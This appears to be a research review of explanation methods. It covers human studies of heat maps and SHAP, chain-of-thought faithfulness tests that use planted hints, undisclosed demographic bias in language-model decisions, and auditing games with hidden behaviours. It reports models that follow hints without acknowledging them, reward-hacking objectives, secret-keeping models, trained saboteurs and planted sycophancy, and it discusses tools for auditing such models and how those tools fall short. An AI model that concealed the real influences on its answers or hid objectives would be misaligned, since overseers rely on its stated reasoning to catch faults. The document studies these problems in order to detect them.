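*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw only the model's price, while others also saw its formula. The simplest formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model's price was the same either way, so any difference in people's estimates came from seeing the formula.

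The formula ignored the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who were shown the formula could see the cause of the error, yet in the first experiment they corrected the price less than those who saw only the price. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than either group.

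In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the model's price, and among them, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. The researchers suspect that the formula's details had distracted people from the odd apartment.

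### Learning to predict the model

The same participants guessed the model's predictions best when they could see the two-part formula. Knowing how a model behaves is therefore different from recognising when it is wrong, and this distinction matters for interpreting a larger test of heat maps.

In that test, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well people learned to predict an image classifier. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new pictures. Some had heat maps during training, but nobody had them during the test, so a map could not simply give the answer away. The *utility* of an explanation method is

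$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied $K$ pictures with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same pictures without them. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

The researchers recruited 1,150 online workers for three tasks. One used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that non-botanists can hardly tell apart. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. The classifiers were wrong on half of the husky and wolf pictures and half of the fox pictures, so participants could not predict their outputs well by recognising the animal alone. Each group had about 30 people and studied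 15 pictures in three rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the last round.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Sham heat map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
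| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

For the biased classifier, Grad-CAM's utility after the last round was 84.1/62.9, or 1.34. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. The sham maps did not help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed rather than from having something extra to look at. This is better evidence than Ribeiro and colleagues' original study of huskies and wolves, which had no such comparison groups.

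None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image influences the network but not which feature of that part matters. If the map marks a fox's ear, for example, the network could be responding to the ear's shape, size or colour. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the marked regions looked alike in both classes. Fel (2024) later concluded in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not to understand a model in complex ones.

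Faithfulness, which the researchers measured with a deletion test, also did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the methods that scored better on this test were slightly less useful. Six methods and three tasks are too few to show that faithfulness does harm, but the result is a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone.

The researchers did not ask participants to name snow as the cue the classifier used. Someone who predicts the classifier's output correctly 84% of the time has probably noticed that it uses the background, but might not consider that a fault.

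### Fifty pictures in a grid

Sixt and colleagues asked about the fault more directly, and compared explanations with a method that any developer can use without them. They drew two kinds of imaginary animal, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in leg position. In the training pictures, colour and the shape of the body's blocks also correlated with the kind of animal, while background and posture did not. To confirm what the network had learned, they changed one attribute at a time. Changing the colour moved the network's output in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random.

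The study randomly assigned 240 online workers with academic degrees to three groups, and kept 192 after checking their written answers. The first group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confident the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. The second saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network gave a different answer. The third saw concepts that a program had found in the network's activations, with example pictures and the matching regions highlighted. Participants then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

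| Attribute | Relevant? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly improve the overall result, but they helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid. They also produced more false alarms about the background. The generated pictures changed the background colour very slightly, and 12 participants took this to mean that the background colour mattered. A developer who looked only at the colour bias result would have greatly overestimated how well counterfactuals worked.

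People did worse with the concepts than they would have by guessing. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so people could not tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. One participant reasoned that if the legs were relevant, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine. Concept scores had done better in the blinded study of 200 people, but in that study the researchers had named each concept.

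### Understanding a biased model

Explanations for tabular data avoid part of this problem because every column already has a name. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested 818 people, mostly without machine learning expertise, on a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and favoured men. Each participant saw seven examples, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations.

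In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of chart, including two versions of SHAP and one of LIME. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers attribute this to people noticing the bias. Each point on the comprehension score went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for an indirect effect of about −0.63. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

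A correlation cannot show what caused what, so they also ran three experiments in which they changed either the chart or the model. The effects below are in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add exact values to a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
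| Redesign the chart to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The lower trust in the first row is a good result, since the model was biased. The last row is more worrying. The model stayed the same, so a supplier could apparently make a biased model look fairer just by changing the chart, with almost no loss of comprehension.

The study does not show how many people found the fault, because participants answered general questions, such as whether the model was fair, and did not have to name sex as the problem. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were listed among its inputs. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations helped. The trust ratings also partly reflected self-interest, since people trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan.

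### Accurate details that hide the rule

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a much cruder model, which predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but only because few candidates fail. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

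The researchers showed 83 online participants eight candidates and the model's prediction for each. One group saw only each candidate's profile and a little about the model's origin. Another also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of each candidate's grades and other details, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

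People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group described the rule correctly, and only three people came close.

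The extra material was misleading as well as irrelevant. Showing every column implied that the model used them all, and showing similar candidates' real results hid that the model failed every Black man. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of too much detail from that of misleading detail. Also, no group saw a faithful explanation, which would have shown race and gender as the only influences. When Kaufman and colleagues added exact values for what drove each decision, people saw more bias, so the content of the extra detail probably matters more than its quantity.

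### Finding the group without understanding the measure

A dashboard can also expose unfairness by showing how a model treats different groups, without explaining how the model works. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They planted biases by age, gender and language fluency in 10,000 artificial records. The dashboard scored each group on four measures of fairness, such as how often the program suggested a vacancy to that group compared with the average.

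The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute and named the group that faced the most bias. Forty-two were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female". Time on the task was the only tested measure that predicted success, though the successful participants were also somewhat younger.

Success did not depend on understanding the measures. The median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People's perceived understanding of the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers, and those with more years of experience did no better than their colleagues.

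These results are encouraging for simple detection, since the dashboard listed the worst-scoring groups on its front page and most people could find them there. But the planted biases are common ones, so some participants may have guessed them, and the researchers could not measure how much the dashboard helped because they had no comparison group without it. Participants also struggled to investigate causes. Only ten used the page designed for investigating causes when asked what else might have contributed to a bias.

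### Whether developers do better

These results may not apply to developers, because most of the participants were online workers who had never built a model. A developer knows her data and how models tend to fail. She can also test a suspicion by changing an input and rerunning the model, which people looking at a fixed set of charts cannot do. This difference matters because engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and developing models, according to earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

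The available evidence on practitioners is not much better. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 14 computer science students and seven professionals to use LIME and SHAP to check a model of Californian house prices. He had planted two faults in the data. He replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records for more expensive houses, and he swapped the names of the longitude and number-of-households columns. The swap made latitude look important in the charts and longitude almost irrelevant, which should look odd because a location depends on both.

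Only two people using SHAP found one of the faults, and only one person using LIME did. Even so, participants generally had confidence in the model and thought they understood it. The group was small and mostly students. Nobody searched for the faults without the tools, so the study can't show whether LIME and SHAP helped. But its results agree with Kaur and colleagues' finding that working data scientists often accepted or overlooked planted flaws.

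Professional experience did not clearly help in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study either. Professional analysts worked faster on typical cases but were not significantly more accurate than the other participants. None of the eight versions of SHAP significantly improved accuracy, although three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50%. The study is only indirect evidence about debugging, because the analysts were judging whether a case was risky, not looking for a defect in the model.

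Weber suspects that experienced users mainly use these tools to confirm what they already suspect. If so, expertise helps by suggesting where to look, much as the message about bathrooms did for the apartment buyers. An experienced developer may need no such message to find a familiar fault, such as a hospital tag, but she has less of an advantage with a fault she has never encountered.

None of these studies measured how large that advantage is. Researchers could give developers a model with an undisclosed fault and their usual debugging tools, give explanations to a random half of them, and count how many in each half name the fault. They would also need to repeat the test with a sound model, because experienced developers may be quicker to suspect faults that are not there.

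## What a language model says about its own biases

A developer can ask a language model why it turned down a job applicant and get an answer in words, with no chart or heat map to interpret. If it is a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering, she can also read that reasoning, called the chain of thought. If either account gives the applicant's age as a reason, she has found a possible bias. If neither does, she has learned much less, because an account can be plausible without being faithful to how the model made its decision. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) states that such accounts are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

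Researchers therefore check the accounts against behaviour, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues checked a heat map by pasting the source tag onto a Ferrari.

### The hint test

The best-known check adds a hint to a question and has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks A.
2. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
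3. If the model now picks C, they conclude that the hint influenced it. They set aside the questions where this does not happen.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the score is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before reasoning models existed. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they inserted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

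In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the test to two reasoning models. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in a minority of cases, and was on average substantially longer when it left the hint out. Anthropic also rewarded models during training for following wrong hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Nobody had trained these models to give false reasons, unlike the models in some tests covered in the next section.

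Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The table shows both of Anthropic's results and some of Young's.

| Model | Date of report | Hint acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | April 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1 | March 2026 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | March 2026 | 89.9% |
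| GPT-OSS-120B | March 2026 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | March 2026 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | March 2026 | 39.7% |

DeepSeek R1 has two very different scores in the table, so the table is not good evidence of a year of progress. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge probably used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint, and the supplier may have updated the model between the two tests.

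The choice of judge alone can change the result a great deal. Young scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor's belief, and sent only the texts with no such phrases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
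| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With the professor, the gap is 43 points. Much of the reasoning apparently mentioned the professor's view without giving it as the reason for the answer. A developer looking for bias needs the stricter standard, because "the applicant is 58" only describes the applicant unless the model gives it as a reason.

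She also needs to read the model's reasoning, not only its final answer. In Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, checking only the final answers missed more than half of the cases in which a model had followed a hint. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, words referring to the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which makes this check harder for them.

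### What the test leaves out

A low score does not always mean that the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C and find real points in its favour, which the reasoning then reports correctly. The reasoning is honest in that case, but a developer still needs to know about the influence it left out. Chance can also lower the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses that the same model can give different answers to the same question. An answer that changes to C by chance is counted as a concealed influence.

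A high score can also be misleading because the test looks only at hints that worked, so reasoning that listed every detail of the prompt as an influence would score 100%. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which researchers insert a word into the input, measure how much the model's probabilities change, and check whether explanations mention the influential words more often than the others.

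The hints also differ from most biases. Tests that use them plant one known cue and look for one known effect, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. A woman's name on a CV is much less conspicuous than a notice that somebody has leaked the answer key. Misleading reasoning also occurs without a planted cue, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it rare on naturally worded prompts. That paper recommends using reasoning to spot unreliable answers, but not to certify good ones.

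### Predicting the next answer

*Counterfactual simulatability* is a broader standard. An explanation meets it if it helps someone predict how the model will answer when the input changes.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning mentions a cue but doesn't reveal its effect on the answer. A woman asked whether it was morally unacceptable to have eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt ended with the user's opinion that the answer was no. GPT-OSS-120B answered no. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion, then argued that taking the doughnut was a minor matter. Without the opinion, the model answered yes. The reasoning would pass a check for whether it mentions the opinion, but someone who believed it would wrongly expect the model to answer no even without the opinion.

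The standard also works when there is no cue. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. That explanation is true, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, when GPT-4 in fact said the opposite.

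Chen and colleagues measured the share of such predictions that came true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = M(x')\bigr]$$

where $C$ is the set of changed questions that the explanation bears on, $h(x')$ is the answer that a reader expects, $M(x')$ is the model's actual answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations, so training a model to please its readers may not improve it. Precision does not measure uplift, however, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation.

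### Two verdicts on self-explanation

Two papers with the same first author appear to disagree about whether models can explain themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models judged from two to four facts whether a person had a high income, a house was expensive or a patient had heart disease. The researchers then asked each model to change the facts so that its own answer would be different. With so few facts, they could run the model on every combination and find the smallest change that worked.

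| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change reversed the answer (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Change was the smallest that would work (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models could propose any change, they changed more than was needed to alter the answer. Asked what would make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the data allowed (10,000 square feet and five bedrooms) in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to affect the answer.

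Overshooting can hide a bias. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan but would have approved the same application from a man. Its explanation that she would have succeeded with twice the income may be true, but it directs attention away from her sex.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, came to a more favourable conclusion using counterfactual simulatability. They collected 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. One of 18 models judged the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

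$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped.

But most of that help did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from averages of 30% to 36%. The drop was consistent, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But it was also small, and a bias peculiar to one model would have to show up in that small difference.

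In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. The gain was lowest for moral dilemmas like this one, at 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. For predicting income, though, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in sex or race than when they did not.

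The two papers are compatible because the first sets a much harder task. If a model writes that high blood pressure counted towards its diagnosis, a reader can better predict its answers even if the model cannot give the exact reading at which its answer would change. Even the best explanations in the second paper removed only about a third of the prediction errors. The papers also tested different models. The 2026 paper included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which might do better on the 2025 test than o3 did.

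*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident, but that the size of the gain depended on how the researchers constructed the changed questions.

### A gain of 35 points, and one of two

Mayne and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the hint test will stop working as models improve, because it only works on models that follow hints. That has not happened yet. In each of the 12 models Young tested, hints changed 20–45% of answers on average, and newer Claude models still follow some wrong hints, though less often than older ones do. Hase and Potts give a stronger reason to doubt the test, though they set out to improve models' scores on it.

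Their method trains a model to write reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers. In the first setting, the simulator reads the model's answer and reasoning for a question with a hint, and predicts what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and trains on the new version. The method doesn't discourage the model from following hints. After training, GPT-OSS-120B still sided with the woman who ate the doughnut, but wrote that it was adjusting its response to match her perspective.

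The score in this setting combines the detection rate, here the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognises, with the false-alarm rate:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

This penalises reasoning that always attributes the answer to the hint. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset of logic problems, detection rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%.

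The second setting had no hints. A language model wrote variations on benchmark questions, for example by asking about "least" instead of "most", and the simulator predicted the answers to them. Training separately for this setting raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

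The figures of 35 and 2 are on different scales, and the questions in the second setting were deliberately hard to predict, so we can't conclude that one kind of faithfulness improved seventeen times as much as the other. The results on transfer are more informative. Training on some hints improved the reasoning about new hints of the same general kind. The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the hint setting and the setting without hints.

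A model can learn to report hints without becoming better at explaining its other decisions. A high score on the hint test is therefore good evidence that the model reports cues like those in the test, but weak evidence that its reasoning would reveal a preference for certain applicants.

### Reasons that leave out race and sex

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for such preferences on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. A language model read 30 of the inputs for each task and proposed attributes that might matter, without seeing the tested model's decisions. For each attribute, a program wrote two versions of every application, for example by changing a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", and the tested model decided on both.

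A single changed decision is weak evidence of bias, because the model might have changed its decision on a rerun anyway. The researchers therefore counted the changes in each direction. If the attribute has no effect, about as many decisions should change in its favour as against it. They reported a bias only if the imbalance was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

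In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without giving sex as a reason, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had found effects of 6 to 12 points on the same CVs in 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to step-by-step reasoning, which seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

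Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A developer who read only one of these explanations would see an ordinary financial judgment.

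The method also found preferences that earlier studies had not looked for, such as one model's preference for Spanish-speaking candidates, although the job description did not require Spanish. To test the method's accuracy, the researchers instructed a model to apply biases either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

The method probably misses some of the worst explanations, however, because it counts an attribute as cited even if the reasoning dismisses it. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant. If the background influenced the decision anyway, that statement was false, but the method would exclude the case because the reasoning mentioned the background.

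Other studies support the main finding. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compared the concepts that explanations implied were influential with those that changed the answers, and found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, though this finding concerns their decisions, not their stated reasons.

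Newer models may be less biased, or their biases may be harder to measure. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic details on how GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored CVs. But for GPT-6 Luna, changing those details altered the shortlist about as much as rescoring unchanged CVs did, and variation of that size could hide a bias of a few points. A developer would need to score each version of a CV several times to tell whether the name on it mattered.

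## What interpretability tools add when auditing language models

A model's stated reasons can leave out a bias, so a developer may want to examine the model's internals as well. This requires special tools and access to the model's weights, and is worthwhile only if it reveals faults that questioning the model would miss. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model and an investigator who does not know the behaviour tries to identify it. A tool's uplift is how much it raises investigators' success rate.

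Many of these games follow *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Their model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in how training scores a model's answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

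Four attempts are too few to show which tools helped. The same people cannot play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the people with a language model agent that could chat with the model under investigation, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

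An auditing game with only a faulty model cannot measure false alarms, so Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which made them easier to catch. With only two harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence, even though neither was flagged.

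### Four tools for looking inside

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes activations in a series of layers, and the last layer's activations determine which token comes next.

A model's final step turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The *logit lens* applies that step to an earlier layer, producing a list of the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. If a model gives hints about the moon but never writes the word, "moon" may still appear near the top of an earlier layer's list.

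A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into features, and even a short text can activate many of them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore ranked the features with the score

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the average activation of feature $f$ in the text and $d_f$ is how often the feature is active in text generally. A feature for full stops scores low because it is active everywhere, while a rare feature that is strongly active scores high.

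Karvonen and colleagues trained their *activation oracle*, which answers questions about another model's activations, on about a million examples. In one of the training tasks, it had to predict the words before or after those that produced the activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders, and each placeholder's own activation $h$ is combined with an activation $v$ from the other model:

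$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* checks whether an oracle is answering from the text alone by taking activations from the same words in different contexts and testing whether the oracle's answers differ.

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it writes. For example, researchers can subtract the activations for a deceptive answer from those for an honest one, and add the difference at every token. If the steered model then describes a behaviour that it had denied, researchers can test whether it has that behaviour.

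### Secrets in the activations

Cywiński and colleagues tried several of these tools on models that kept a secret (a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender). A smaller language model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret from a question and the secret-keeping model's reply, with or without a tool's output. In ordinary conversations, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

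The researchers then took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings did not help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control addresses the dead-salmon problem by showing that the useful information came from the planted secret, not from the tools or the text.

Even so, black-box techniques worked better. The best of them have the model continue text that the auditor has begun. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these techniques revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain little trace of it for a white-box tool to find.

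Activation oracles later narrowed the gap. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle beat the earlier white-box tools on all three kinds of secret (59% against 52% for the encoded instructions) and matched or beat the best black-box technique on two.

### Fifty-six models with a hidden behaviour

An auditor who knows that the secret is a word or a gender has a much easier task than a developer who does not know what kind of fault to look for. The task in AuditBench is closer to the developer's. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need particular circumstances, as when a model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions or gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

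Each behaviour appears in four versions of the model. Two versions learned it from documents describing it, and two from example conversations. Within each pair, one version resists questioning more strongly than the other.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

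| Tool added to chat | Behaviour found |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer already begun, prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, prompts from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
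| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. In each, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent received all the replies. Without the second model's prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat.

The success of white-box tools depended on the version of the model. This table gives their average effect, compared with chat alone:

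| Source of the behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Change with white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Lower | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Higher | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Lower | Less than 1 point |
| Example conversations | Higher | −3.8 points |

White-box tools clearly helped only on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. That average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success by 11 points, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%, 11 points more than chat alone. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering were the strongest, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally gave little benefit. But the best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models.

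On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in it.

The figures come from the latest version of AuditBench. In an earlier set of models, a data error made many of the more resistant ones add an invented user reply after their own answer. The researchers found this by checking 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

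The success rates also depend on a lenient rule that counts the agent as successful if any of its ten guesses is right. An investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without running any test and succeed 71% of the time. The agent did not have that list, but a tool that merely prompted it to guess more common faults would raise its score. AuditBench includes no fault-free models, so it cannot show how often a tool would lead the agent to report a fault that was not there.

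### Evidence that the agent did not use

In one case, white-box tools made a large difference. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder helped because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better than the activation oracle, succeeding in 15 runs each.

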